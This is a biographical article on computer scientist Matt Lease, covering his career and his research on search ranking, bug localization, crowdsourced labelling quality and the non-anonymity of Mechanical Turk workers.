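# Matt Lease: career and research from Brown University to UT Austin

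## Education, posts and current role

Matthew (Matt) Lease is a computer scientist and a professor at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin), where he has taught since 2009. He studies search engines, data labelling by paid online workers, and systems in which people and AI work together on tasks such as fact-checking and social media moderation. He also works part-time as an Amazon Scholar and co-directs CosmicAI, an institute on AI for astronomy. He helped found Good Systems, UT Austin's research programme on responsible AI.

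Lease's oldest line of research is information retrieval (IR), the study of how to find and rank documents that answer a person's query. For example, a web search engine given "knee pain after running" has to rank the useful pages above millions of others containing the same words. When he received tenure, Lease told the UT Austin School of Information that commercial web search was only "the tip of the iceberg". Much of his early grant money at Texas funded work on searching recorded speech, which is harder because there is no text to search until a person or program transcribes it.

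Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of how computers analyse and produce human language. Its uses include machine translation and detecting hate speech in posts.

Researchers in both fields build and test their programs on examples that people have labelled, or annotated. One person might mark a post as "hate speech", and another might mark a web page as "relevant" to a query. A project may need many thousands of these annotations, more than a professor and a few students can produce, so researchers turned to crowdsourcing, or giving many small tasks to a large number of people online, usually for pay. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, a worker might judge twenty web pages for a few cents each. Lease has spent most of his career working on how to get reliable data this way, given that some workers are careless and some questions have no single right answer.

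Human computation is a slightly wider idea: building people's judgements into a computer system as one of its working parts. In the mid-2010s, the UT Austin School of Information's page for Lease's laboratory described it as using people for tasks beyond the best AI, such as interpreting text or images. Those examples have dated, but the related term "human-in-the-loop" has aged better because it does not depend on what machines cannot do. It describes any system that leaves some decisions or corrections to a person, such as a filter that deletes obvious spam and passes doubtful posts to a moderator.

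### From Seattle to Austin

Lease earned a B.Sc. in computer science at the University of Washington in Seattle in 1999, then an M.Sc. (2004) and a Ph.D. (2010) in the same subject at Brown University in Rhode Island. The dates come from *Matthew Lease*, the UT Austin School of Information's current profile of him. He credits his success to two mentors from his undergraduate years, Ira Kalet and Gaetano Borriello.

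Before joining UT Austin, Lease spent time at several research groups. On his web page, *Matthew Lease*, he lists Intel Research Seattle, the Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics at Charles University in Prague, the Spoken Language Systems Laboratory at Saarland University in Germany, the Center for Intelligent Information Retrieval (CIIR) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Brown's Laboratory for Linguistic Information Processing. He gives no dates for these stays. CIIR lists him among its alumni. The groups at Charles, Saarland and Brown worked on language and speech, while CIIR worked on search, the area of his doctoral research.

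Lease began teaching at the UT Austin School of Information in 2009, according to the school's *Dr. Lease Wins Two "Test of Time" Awards in 2024* (2024). He seems to have started before receiving his Ph.D. from Brown, which is dated 2010. The school, or iSchool, was an unusual place for a computer scientist because it also trained school librarians and taught the care of archives. He kept ties with the computer science department, and many of his student co-authors came from there.

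Interest in crowdsourcing grew quickly during Lease's first years at Texas, and he did much of the work of organising events on it. He ran crowdsourcing workshops at search conferences in 2010 and 2011, and he and Omar Alonso taught tutorials on it at three conferences in 2011 alone. From 2011 to 2013 he, Gabriella Kazai and Mark Smucker ran the crowdsourcing track at TREC, an annual exercise in which research groups test their methods on shared data. In 2012 he was also one of 45 researchers who drew up a list of long-term problems for information retrieval.

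### Three early career awards

In 2012 and 2013, three US federal agencies gave Lease early-career awards. The awards totaled $1.14 million, based on the amounts UT Austin News (2013) reported when it announced the largest one.

Lease's $550,000 CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran from March 2013 to February 2019 and supported work on quality control in crowdsourcing. Researchers in several separate communities had proposed statistical methods for catching bad crowd work, but they seldom compared those methods on the same data, and nearly all of them worked only on Mechanical Turk. Lease therefore concluded in *CAREER*, his summary of the project, that nobody could say which method was best and that the savings people praised crowdsourcing for "often remain elusive in practice". He proposed to compare the methods across different tasks, amounts of data and pools of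 workers, and to publish the code and data so that others could repeat the comparison.

The other two awards concerned recorded speech. Spontaneous talk is full of false starts and interruptions, which made automatic transcription unreliable at the time, and careful transcription by hand is expensive. Lease wanted to combine software with crowd workers to make old conversations as easy to search as old emails.

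One of these awards was a $300,000 Young Faculty Award from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA (2026) lists Lease in the 2012 class, with a project called *Blending Crowdsourcing with Automation for Fast, Cheap, & Accurate Analysis of Spontaneous Speech*. DARPA says the award is meant to develop scientists who will focus their careers on defence and national security, though Lease's later career did not obviously have that focus.

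The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), which funds American libraries and museums, gave $290,000 for a three-year project on archives of conversational speech. The test case was MALACH, a collection of oral history interviews with Holocaust eyewitnesses from the Shoah Foundation at the University of Southern California. According to IMLS's project record, *University of Texas at Austin*, Lease was to compare what six crowdsourcing platforms could and could not do, test tasks on a small scale, and then expand the ones that worked. The project aimed to find a cheaper way to preserve and catalogue such recordings, one that other archives could copy.

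Andrew Dillon, then dean of UT Austin's School of Information, told the school that winning three awards in one year was "unprecedented in my experience", though as Lease's own dean he had every reason to be pleased. There is some firmer evidence of how selective the DARPA award was. For the 2013 class, the agency chose 25 of 226 applicants, or 11 per cent. Lease's class was about twice as large, with 51 recipients, three of them from UT Austin.

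### Tenure, promotion and honours

Lease then received tenure and was promoted to associate professor. The UT Austin School of Information's news list, *All News*, dates the announcement to 1 January 2015. The exact day is doubtful, because the list gives the same date for a report of an open house held on 8 May, and it may just be the website's default. The year seems about right, since UT Austin normally reviews assistant professors in their sixth year, which for someone who started in 2009 was the academic year 2014–15.

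Lease became an associate professor around 2015. He was promoted to full professor sometime between spring 2019, when his own page still listed him as associate professor, and December 2024, when the school was calling him professor.

In early 2025 the UT Austin School of Information also listed Lease as Director of Doctoral Studies and Assistant Graduate Advisor. He no longer directs the doctoral programme. The school announced in *Profs. Howison, Fleischmann Assume New Roles on iSchool Leadership Team* (2025) that Ken Fleischmann would direct it for the new academic year, and according to the school he still held the job in February 2026. Lease's only title on his current profile is "Professor".

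Two learned societies have honoured him for his career as a whole. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, made him a Distinguished Member in 2022, one of 67 that year by its own count. Candidates need at least 15 years of professional experience and a significant achievement in computing. Up to a tenth of ACM's members can hold the grade, so it marks solid standing in the profession but is much less exclusive than a prize. He is also a Senior Member of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In September 2014, he attended the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, which brings young computer scientists and mathematicians together with winners of the Turing Award and the Fields Medal.

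### The School of Computing

Lease's school, the School of Information, became part of the new School of Computing in autumn 2026, so most biographies of him, which place him in the School of Information, are out of date. The School of Information had been a separate school since 1948, according to The Daily Texan, the university's student newspaper. On 19 February 2026, the University of Texas System's regents approved a plan to merge it with the Department of Computer Science and the Department of Statistics and Data Sciences. The School of Computing is part of the College of Natural Sciences, which wrote in August, in *Newly Renamed School of Health and Human Sciences Looks to its Future*, that it was opening the new school that fall.

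The iSchool continues as a department. Fleischmann had become its interim dean in February, and the school's current profile, *Ken Fleischmann*, lists him as chair of the Department of Information (iSchool) in the School of Computing, so as of late 2026 Lease is a professor in that department. Lease is also affiliated with the university's Oden Institute. His UT Austin profile there, *Matthew Lease*, still listed him in the School of Information in July 2026, just before the change.

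UT Austin's president, Jim Davis, promised in *A New School of Computing Within the College of Natural Sciences* that students would stay on their existing degree programmes after the merger and gain access to more courses. UT Austin News reported in *UT Launches New School of Computing* that the university had also committed to hiring for 50 faculty positions. Fleischmann (2026) told the iSchool in *New Opportunities in the School of Computing* that some of that hiring would be there. Lease had worked across information and computer science for 17 years, and the reorganisation put both fields in one school.

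### The laboratory and its students

Lease runs the Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence and Human-Centered Computing (AI&HCC). In 2019 it was still called the Information Retrieval and Crowdsourcing Lab, and the new name covers a wider range of work. Its members build datasets and AI models, and they measure both a model's accuracy and its effects on users. When a model is not good enough to run alone, they design an interface that lets a person step in and often gives some explanation of the model's output. The main recent theme has been content moderation, including what the laboratory calls "human-safe" practices, which are ways to protect moderators from the material they review.

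UT Austin, on the laboratory's page, names four people who completed doctorates there:

| Student | Ph.D. | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Hyunjoon Jung | 2015 | Adobe |
| Ye Zhang | 2019 | Google |
| An Thanh Nguyen | 2020 | not listed |
| Md. Mustafizur Rahman | 2021 | Microsoft |

The page does not list their thesis titles, but papers written with Lease show what three of them worked on. Jung tried to predict how good a crowd worker's next label would be. One of his methods was matrix factorization, which is also used to recommend films. It uses an incomplete table of workers and tasks to estimate how well a worker would do on a task they have never tried, so that the system can send each task to someone suited to it. Jung won a silver prize from Samsung in 2015 for a related paper on predicting the accuracy of people who judge search results.

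Nguyen worked on combining labels from people who disagree, often with the computer scientist Byron Wallace as a third author. Nguyen later worked on fact-checking tools that let users see how the system reached its verdict. Rahman used information retrieval methods to choose which posts people should label for a hate speech dataset.

The list of master's students is longer and includes thesis titles for several of them. Aashish Sheshadri, who finished in 2014 and went to PayPal, wrote about evaluating search engines, with Kristen Grauman of the computer science department as co-supervisor. Yiheng (Sam) Su's 2023 thesis was about explaining a model's decision by pointing to similar examples, and Sukanya Thapa's, from the same year, was about managing the workers who label data. Utkarsh Mujumdar designed a search system that presents several perspectives on a question. It uses a large language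 model with retrieval-augmented generation, meaning the model first looks up documents and writes its answer from them. Mujumdar's thesis won a Dean's Choice Award.

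## Search experiments: the Brown doctorate and later work

Lease did his doctoral research in the Brown Laboratory for Linguistic Information Processing, where he worked with Mark Johnson and Eugene Charniak, his adviser. Brown University's *PhD Theses* lists his thesis, *Beyond keywords: finding information more accurately and easily using natural language*, under 2010.

Charniak built parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "the minister criticised the bank in Washington", for example, a parser has to determine whether "in Washington" indicates where the bank is or where the minister was speaking.

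Much of Lease's early work was on parsing ordinary conversation, with its false starts and corrections. One of his examples is "I want a flight to Boston, no, Chicago". The speaker wants to go to Chicago, but a search engine that indexes every word will file the recording under both cities. In 2006 Lease, Johnson and Charniak published a journal article on recognising such slips automatically, which Academic Tree's *Eugene Charniak, Ph.D* lists among Charniak's publications. In the same year Lease and Johnson wrote *Early Deletion of Fillers in Processing Conversational Speech*, on removing words that carry no meaning of their own.

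Speech parsers were also awkward to score. The standard scores compare a parser's analysis with a person's analysis of the same words, so they don't work when the speech recogniser gets a word wrong, which nearly always happens somewhere in a transcript. Roark, Harper, Charniak, Lease and colleagues addressed this with *SParseval* (2006), a public tool whose scores tolerate mismatched words.

### The 2007 proposal

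For his thesis, Lease wanted to use this kind of language analysis to improve search. He began the work during his stay in Prague. He set out the plan in *Natural Language Processing for Information Retrieval* (Lease, 2007) so that other researchers could criticise it.

Researchers had been trying to use grammar in search since the 1960s, with little success. Search engines still mostly treated a document as a "bag of words", counting the words and ignoring how they fit together. Matching whole phrases improved results by about 10 per cent, but using grammar to choose the phrases added little.

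Lease thought using grammar in search was worth trying again, partly because parsers had become much better. Charniak's parser could now recover 92 per cent of the phrases that people had marked by hand in newspaper text. But he thought how researchers used the grammar mattered more than how accurately they recovered it. They had mostly used it to pick out pairs of words to match. One "simple, untried idea" was to use a word's part of speech to help decide the word's weight.

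He also thought researchers were testing on the wrong queries. Most published work used queries of a few words, because that is what people typed into web search engines. One TREC topic has the title "acquisitions", which is too short for a parser or a person to interpret well. Its longer versions explain that the searcher wants proposed acquisitions involving a US company and a foreign one, with both companies named. Lease expected language analysis to help most with these longer versions, because a search engine that only counts words makes little use of the extra detail that a person finds informative. He suspected a vicious circle in which people wrote short queries because of how search engines worked, and researchers therefore studied short queries.

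Lease accepted that his methods might be too slow for the web. He would consider the research successful if deeper analysis clearly improved search on a collection of the size researchers normally used.

The proposal also covered recorded speech. About a decade earlier, the organisers of TREC's speech track had declared searching speech a "solved problem", but they had tested it on broadcast news, which is well organised and repeats its main facts. In conversation, speech recognisers make more mistakes, topics run into each other, and sentences are much shorter, with perhaps six or seven words on the telephone compared with about 30 in a newspaper. Lease and Charniak had already worked on searching interviews, and the DARPA and IMLS awards that Lease won at Texas addressed the same problem.

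### Regression Rank

Lease's adviser was a specialist in parsing, and much of the search expertise behind his doctoral work came from CIIR at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He wrote his first 2009 paper on long queries, *Regression Rank*, with two CIIR researchers, James Allan and Bruce Croft. *Regression Rank* uses the TREC query "What criticisms have been made of World Bank policies, activities or personnel?" as its example. People would find this clearer than "World Bank Criticism", but search engines of the time tended to do worse with it.

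The reason lies in how they scored documents. In the standard method that the authors started from, the search engine adds up one number for each word $w$ in the query:

$$\text{score}(D)=\sum_w q_w \log p(w\mid D)$$

Here $p(w\mid D)$ is roughly the share of document $D$ that consists of the word $w$, with a small adjustment so that one missing word does not rule the document out. The weight $q_w$ is the importance of the word in the query. The standard method sets it by counting how often the word appears in the query, so every word that appears once gets the same weight. This works for "World Bank Criticism", where all three words matter. In the long version, "personnel" counts as much as "bank", so a document about some other organisation's personnel policies can rank too high.

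Regression Rank keeps this formula and changes the weights. It learns them from old queries for which people have already marked the relevant documents:

1. For each old query, the program tries many shortened versions, each with at most six of the original words. It runs a search with each version and measures how well the search ranks the relevant documents.
2. It combines all the versions into one set of word weights, counting the more successful versions more heavily. A word that keeps turning up in good versions ends up with a high weight. The authors could have just taken the best version, but then a small error in predicting its weights might have spoiled the ranking.
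3. It describes each word by a set of features, such as how many documents contain the word, where it stands in the query and whether it is a noun. Features carry over to new queries in a way that words do not. Knowing that "bank" mattered in one query is no help with a query about whales, but knowing that words found in few documents tend to matter might be.
4. It works out how the features relate to the weights, and uses the result to predict weights for the words of a new query.

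The last step uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method with an exact solution:

$$W^{*}=(\beta I+X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}Y$$

$Y$ is the list of good weights found for the words of the old queries. $X$ is a table with a row for each of those words and a column for each feature, and $X^{T}$ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. $W^{*}$, the result, contains one number per feature, which is how much that feature raises or lowers a word's weight. $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent $-1$ means the inverse of a matrix. The constant $\beta$, set to 1, discourages large values in $W^{*}$. Without it the method is ordinary least squares, which often fits chance patterns in the old queries that do not recur in new ones.

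This work uses much less grammar than the 2007 proposal might have suggested. Lease's idea about parts of speech remained as one of 21 feature types, and it only separated nouns and verbs from all other words. The authors ran a full parser on every query to identify these parts of speech, which they admitted was "a bit of over-engineering". The features with the strongest effects were simple counts of how often a word occurs in the collection and how many documents contain it.

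### How well it worked

Lease and his co-authors tested the method on three test collections. A test collection is a fixed set of documents, queries and human relevance judgements, which lets researchers compare search methods on the same material. Robust04 has about 528,000 news articles and roughly 250 queries, W10g has 1.7 million web pages and roughly 100 queries, and GOV2 has 25 million web pages and roughly 150 queries.

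The authors used five-fold cross-validation. They split the queries into five groups, trained the program on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. Their main measure was mean average precision (MAP), a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how near the top a method ranks the relevant documents, averaged over queries. Lease and colleagues reported these scores:

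| Query and method | Robust04 | W10g | GOV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short query, equal weights | 25.32 | 19.49 | 29.61 |
| Long query, equal weights | 24.51 | 18.61 | 25.22 |
| Long query, Key Concepts | 25.91 | 20.40 | 27.44 |
| Long query, Regression Rank | 27.33 | 22.01 | 27.35 |
| Oracle: perfect prediction of the weights | 32.01 | 27.95 | 33.43 |
| Oracle: best choice of words | 35.07 | 31.75 | 36.03 |

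Regression Rank improved results for long queries on all three collections, by 2.1 to 3.4 points. The authors had developed it on 149 of the Robust04 queries, so W10g and GOV2 are fairer tests. The gain was largest on W10g and smallest on GOV2, where short queries still gave better results.

Key Concepts, an earlier method by Michael Bendersky and Croft, did about as well as Regression Rank on GOV2 and worse on the other two collections. It learned from queries in which people had marked the most important phrase. Regression Rank was more practical because it needed only relevance judgements, which every test collection already has. The Regression Rank paper also pointed out that people often misjudge which part of a complicated query matters.

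Judged by the first few results rather than by MAP, long queries were not always worse to begin with. On W10g, 39 per cent of the top five results for long queries were relevant even with equal weights, against 31 per cent for short queries.

The two "oracle" rows are scores that no real search engine could reach, because the program uses the relevance judgements for the query it is answering. In the first, it gets the weights that the regression was meant to predict. In the second, it uses the best shortened version it found of each query. On Robust04, perfect prediction would have added 7.5 points to the score for equal weights, and Regression Rank added 2.8. Better weights for the same words could still have raised the score a lot, although predicting those weights may well require some understanding of the question.

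### Phrases and nearby words

Regression Rank ignores which words stand next to each other. Lease (2009), in *An Improved Markov Random Field Model for Supporting Verbose Queries*, combined it with a method that does not. Donald Metzler and Croft had published that method in 2005. A Markov random field is a probability model that one can draw as a network, with links between the things that directly affect each other. In this one, links join each query word to the document and to the next word in the query. The search engine then scores each document by adding three parts:

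$$0.85\,f_T+0.10\,f_O+0.05\,f_U$$

$f_T$ is the score for single words, $f_O$ for exact phrases such as "World Bank", and $f_U$ for neighbouring query words that appear within a window of eight words in the document.

The original Markov random field gave equal weight to everything within each part, so "bank policies" counted as much as "World Bank". Lease used Regression Rank to set the weights of the single words and left the weights of phrases and nearby words unchanged. MAP on long queries rose to 28.48 on Robust04, 23.05 on W10g and 29.51 on GOV2. These scores were 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than Regression Rank alone and 2.1 to 3.9 points higher than the original method.

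On GOV2 the long queries now scored almost as high as the short ones, at 29.61, though that comparison favors the new method because the short queries used only single words. These scores are averages, and about a third of the queries did worse than they had with the original Markov random field.

A more serious limitation appeared when Lease added pseudo-relevance feedback. With this technique, the search engine runs a query once, assumes that the top results are relevant and adds words from them to the query. He had already used it in *Incorporating Relevance and Psuedo-relevance Feedback in the Markov Random Field Model* (2008), his entry for a TREC exercise. There, feedback and the original Markov random field together raised average precision on short GOV2 queries from 29.18 to 35.28. (He also reported that he had misread the rules and probably tuned the system badly as a result.)

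In the 2009 paper he added this kind of feedback to both the old and the new Markov random field. On the held-out test queries, the new model's lead shrank to 0.21 points on Robust04 and 0.54 on GOV2, neither statistically significant. It still led by 3.2 points on W10g. A search engine that already used feedback might therefore have gained very little from the better word weights.

Lease had not yet tried to learn weights for the phrases, but he tested how much that might help. For 146 Robust04 queries, he gave the original Markov random field only the most useful pair of neighbouring words in each query, and MAP rose from 21.10 to 24.02. A second pair added almost nothing, and further pairs made the results worse. This was another oracle experiment, since he needed the relevance judgements to know which pair to keep.

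He also tried letting the words of a phrase appear in either order, so that "World Bank" would also match "bank world". This changed MAP by at most 0.2 points, a slightly disappointing result for a project meant to bring grammar into search.

### Finding bugs with a search engine

At Texas, Lease helped apply search methods to computer code. Ripon Saha, who worked on software engineering, took Lease's class on information retrieval, and the two wrote a paper with Sarfraz Khurshid and Dewayne Perry of the university's electrical and computer engineering department. They presented the paper, *Improving Bug Localization using Structured Information Retrieval*, in 2013 at ASE, a conference on automated software engineering.

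When a user reports a bug in a large program, a developer first has to find which file, out of perhaps thousands, contains the mistake. Lease and his colleagues treated this as a search problem. The bug report is the query, the source files are the documents, and the search engine ranks the files by how likely they are to need fixing. This works because bug reports and code often share words. One report for Eclipse, a tool for programmers, described a "pinned console" that did not stay on top, and the file developers eventually fixed was called ConsoleView.

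Earlier tools treated each file as plain text, but code has a structure that a program can read reliably. BLUiR, the tool Lease and his coauthors built, separates the names of classes (the main building blocks of a program), methods (the operations classes can perform) and variables from one another and from the comments programmers write for each other. It also separates a bug report's short summary from its longer description. Without this separation, a useful match on a class name can get lost among hundreds of variable names and comments.

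Programmers run words together in names such as "ConsoleView". Earlier tools typically split these into parts, "console" and "view", but BLUiR also stores the whole name. This is useful because bug reports often contain error messages or bits of code with the full name in them. In AspectJ, one of the projects the authors studied, about half of the bug descriptions contained the exact name of a class that developers later had to fix.

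The authors tested BLUiR on about 3,400 bugs from four open-source projects and compared it with BugLocator, one of the best tools of the time. BugLocator could also use records of similar bugs that developers had already fixed. Even without those records, BLUiR beat BugLocator on three projects and matched it on the fourth.

Some of that success had little to do with the structure of code. The authors built BLUiR on Indri, an ordinary search program. Unmodified Indri already beat BugLocator when neither tool used records of past bugs. Software engineers had been reinventing methods that search researchers had refined years earlier, such as correcting for document length. The authors' improvements then raised accuracy significantly.

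ASE (2024) gave this paper a Most Influential Paper award, one of two for papers published about ten years earlier. In their award talk, *Improving Bug Localization using Structured Retrieval*, Saha, Lease and colleagues (2024) sorted the work citing the paper by subject. Of roughly 400 citations, 234 came from work on locating faults and another 99 from other research on bugs, so the paper's influence has been mainly in software engineering.

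In the same talk the authors said that neural models had transformed search and language processing since their work. The methods in all these papers predate that change. A neural language model can use the context of a whole long question to identify which words matter, without hand-designed features. It can also rewrite the question before the search. *Improving IR-based Bug Localization with Semantics-Driven Query Reduction* (2025), from Dalhousie University in Canada, applies this to bug reports, using a large language model to help identify the faulty code and to reformulate the query for an ordinary search engine.

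## Experiments with paid online workers, and the work with Amazon

The scores in Lease's search experiments depended on people who had read documents and judged whether each was relevant to a query. TREC used trained assessors for this, but they were slow and costly. The collections also kept growing, and assessors could read only a tiny share of one as large as GOV2.

Around 2010, Amazon's Mechanical Turk offered a cheap alternative. A researcher, whom Amazon calls a "requester", posts a batch of small tasks with a price for each, and workers choose which ones to do. The requester checks the answers and pays for the acceptable ones, but cannot easily tell whether a worker read the page or just clicked.

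Lease began by testing how to set up tasks for paid online workers. In *Crowdsourcing Document Relevance Assessment with Mechanical Turk* (2010), Grady and Lease varied four features of a relevance-judging task and measured the cost, speed and accuracy of the answers. They described the results as largely inconclusive.

In the same period, Lease gave the tutorials with Omar Alonso and ran the TREC Crowdsourcing Track with Gabriella Kazai and Mark Smucker. In its first year, research groups in the track could either collect judgements from a crowd or combine judgements that the organisers supplied. Lease also ran two of the early workshops with Vitor Carvalho and Emine Yilmaz, one on using crowds to evaluate search engines and the other on crowdsourcing for search and data mining.

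For one set of labels from a 2010 TREC exercise, 722 workers on Mechanical Turk gave 18,479 judgements on 3,275 pairs of a query and a web page, or between five and six per pair. The most popular answer for each pair was still the wrong grade about 35 per cent of the time.

### Combining several answers

The usual protection against careless workers is to ask several people the same question and combine their answers. The simplest way is a majority vote, which treats all workers as equally reliable. Suppose that three workers judge one web page, and that their past accuracy is known:

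| Worker | Past accuracy | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | relevant | 2.94 |
| Ben | 60% | not relevant | 0.41 |
| Carl | 60% | not relevant | 0.41 |

By majority vote the page is not relevant, two to one. The last column gives each worker a weight based on accuracy $p$:

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Ana's weight of 2.94 is greater than Ben and Carl's combined weight of about 0.81, so the weighted answer is "relevant". If the workers make mistakes independently, and the page was equally likely to be relevant or not beforehand, Ana has an 89 per cent chance of being right.

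A worker who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 20 per cent of the time gets a negative weight, so the program counts that worker's answers as evidence for the opposite label. This can help when a worker has misread the instructions and swapped the two labels.

The requester rarely knows the workers' accuracy in advance. They can measure it by mixing in "gold" questions, which have known answers, or estimate it from the labels themselves. For the second method, a program starts with rough answers, perhaps from a majority vote, and measures how often each worker agrees with them. It then uses those accuracies as weights to work out better answers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation.

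A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a worker makes more mistakes on relevant or irrelevant pages. A cautious worker might recognise only 40 per cent of relevant pages but 98 per cent of irrelevant ones. This worker's "relevant" label is strong evidence, because the worker is 20 times as likely to give it to a relevant page as to an irrelevant one. The same worker's "not relevant" label is weak evidence. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each worker's error rate separately for each kind of item. It needs more data per worker, which is a problem on Mechanical Turk, where many people do a few tasks and leave.

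### SQUARE

By 2013 researchers had proposed many such methods, but most people who used crowd labels still took a majority vote. In *SQUARE* (2013), Sheshadri and Lease asked whether this was "mere ignorance, naivety, or laziness", or whether the better methods were not worth the extra effort. They made the kind of comparison Lease had proposed in his CAREER project.

Sheshadri and Lease compared seven methods on ten datasets, two of which were versions of the same relevance judgements. All the labels came from real workers. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was positive, whether a face was smiling and whether a photograph of a waterbird showed a duck. Each dataset had reference answers for scoring the methods, though Sheshadri and Lease warned that these could contain errors too.

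They also simulated better and worse workers. They kept the record of who had labelled which item, but replaced the labels with new ones generated at a chosen level of accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the seven datasets with two possible labels:

| Method | What it estimates | Real labels, no known answers | Real labels, half the answers known | Simulated workers, 65% accurate on average |
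|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | nothing | 79.2 | 79.2 | 67.2 |
| ZenCrowd | each worker's accuracy | 77.2 | 78.7 | 77.8 |
| GLAD | worker skill and item difficulty | 78.7 | 79.2 | 70.3 |
| Naive Bayes | error rates by kind of item, from known answers | – | 80.5 | – |
| Dawid–Skene | error rates by kind of item | 82.2 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| Raykar | the same, with prior assumptions about workers | 80.9 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
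| CUBAM | worker skill and bias, item difficulty | 81.5 | – | 67.6 |

On the real labels, the 1979 method did best when no answers were known, beating majority vote by three points. ZenCrowd, which weights workers by accuracy much as in the example above, did slightly worse than majority vote. Weighting helps only if the program can estimate the weights well, and one number per worker can't show whether someone leans towards a particular answer.

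No method was best on every dataset. Majority vote was right 94 per cent of the time on one dataset, about the order of events in a text, and the other methods could not improve on it. But in significance tests, that was the only one of the seven datasets on which majority vote tied for best.

The gaps were much larger with simulated workers. The authors suspected this was partly an artefact, because they had drawn the workers' accuracies from a bell curve, which real accuracies do not follow. The three-point gain on real labels is probably a better guide to what a requester could expect. Dawid–Skene needs no extra labels, so it seems a sensible default.

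Sheshadri and Lease released SQUARE's code and data so that others could add methods, and version 2.0 followed in October 2015. In 2024 the SQUARE paper won the first Test of Time and Impact Award from HCOMP, the AAAI conference on human computation and crowdsourcing. Only papers from 2013 and 2014 were eligible, according to the University of Texas at Austin, but the university's School of Information says that SQUARE was also the most cited HCOMP paper of the past decade.

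The methods in SQUARE work only if workers choose from a fixed list of answers. Two people who translate the same sentence, or draw a box around the same car, will almost never produce identical answers, so the methods can't count how many workers agree. Alexander Braylan and Lease worked on this problem from 2019, and Alonso joined them for papers in 2022 and 2023. Lease explained an approach in a 2021 talk. The user chooses a way to measure the distance between two answers, such as the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. The software then works out which answers are most typical and which are outliers.

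### Asking workers for their reasons

Besides combining labels to correct for bad work, Lease looked for ways to get better work from the start, such as requiring workers to justify their answers.

Lease ran an experiment with Tyler McDonnell of UT Austin, Mucahid Kutlu and Tamer Elsayed in which workers on Mechanical Turk judged how relevant web pages were to search queries. Some workers also had to supply a rationale, a passage from the page that supported their judgement. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), they analysed about 10,000 judgements. Judgements with rationales were more reliable, and workers with some experience of the task took almost no extra time to give a rationale.

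The small effect on time makes sense because anyone who judges a page properly has to find the relevant part anyway. The extra work falls mainly on people who would otherwise have guessed.

A rationale also lets the requester check a worker's judgment. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues pointed out in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020) that it is hard to enforce quality when a task is subjective and nobody can see how a judge reached a decision. If a worker calls a page about river banks relevant to "World Bank criticism", the requester cannot tell from the label alone whether the worker was careless or had found a useful paragraph further down, but can tell from the passage the worker gave as a rationale.

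The 2016 paper won HCOMP's best paper award. Lease edited that year's proceedings with Arpita Ghosh. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the longer 2020 version in its track for award-winning conference papers. Kutlu and Lease continued to work on evaluating search engines, and their 2019 paper with Soumyajit Gupta and Vivek Khetan won Best Student Paper at the European Conference on Information Retrieval.

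### Visible gold

Some tasks take far more effort than others, and nobody knows how much until someone has done them. A worker drawing a box around every object of some type might find two in one photograph and forty in the next. If both photographs pay the same, being thorough on the second lowers the worker's hourly pay.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann, McKinney, Lease and colleagues (2021) studied a task in which workers drew boxes around objects in pictures, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. When a picture needed more boxes, workers drew them less accurately and missed more objects.

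The researchers then tried several standard methods for improving crowd work, but only "visible gold" helped. Requesters usually hide gold questions among the ordinary ones to catch bad workers. With visible gold, workers get feedback on these questions as they go, so they can see how accurate they have been and correct their mistakes. After some refinements, the method improved the accuracy of the boxes by 7 per cent over the baseline.

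This gain is modest and comes from one kind of image task. The requester also has to pay for correct answers to the gold questions, which cost the most for the crowded pictures that cause the problem.

Workers sometimes mislabel data because the instructions are unclear. A worker asked to label pictures of dogs, for example, may not know whether a toy dog counts. For *In Search of Ambiguity* (2022), Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease asked workers to find such doubtful cases before the labelling began. The requester decided how to label some of them and added them to the instructions as examples. Workers given the clearer instructions labelled images more accurately.

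### The workers themselves

Lease also co-wrote *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013) with Kittur, Nickerson, Bernstein and four others, and put it online in December 2012. They asked whether crowd work could become a job they would want their own children to do. They feared it would remain assembly-line piecework, and set out twelve areas for research, including job design, reputation and ways for workers to collaborate. *New Scientist* and *The New York Times* covered the paper.

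In March 2013 Lease and colleagues from six universities announced that workers on Mechanical Turk were much easier to identify than most people thought. Requesters saw each worker only as a seemingly anonymous code of 14 letters and numbers, but Amazon used the same code for the worker's activity on its shopping site. A web search for the code often turned up the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases a real name and photograph, according to UT Austin News' *Amazon’s Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013).

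This mattered for research because academics were recruiting study participants on Mechanical Turk, and some had posted their data online with the worker codes included. If a psychologist asked workers about depression and published the answers beside the codes, a reader could look up who had given which answer.

In *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous*, a message to other information scientists, Lease (2013) warned that the finding might change which projects counted as research on human subjects and so needed oversight from institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people at US universities. He asked researchers to stop posting worker codes, and added that some workers had explicitly requested this anyway. Researchers lose very little by making this change. Methods such as those in SQUARE depend on which labels came from the same person, but a made-up number for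 each worker shows that just as well.

Lease thought researchers could keep using Mechanical Turk, but they and their participants had to recognise that participants might not be anonymous, including in studies already under way. *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (Lease, Hullman and colleagues, 2013) also made recommendations to workers, requesters and Amazon.

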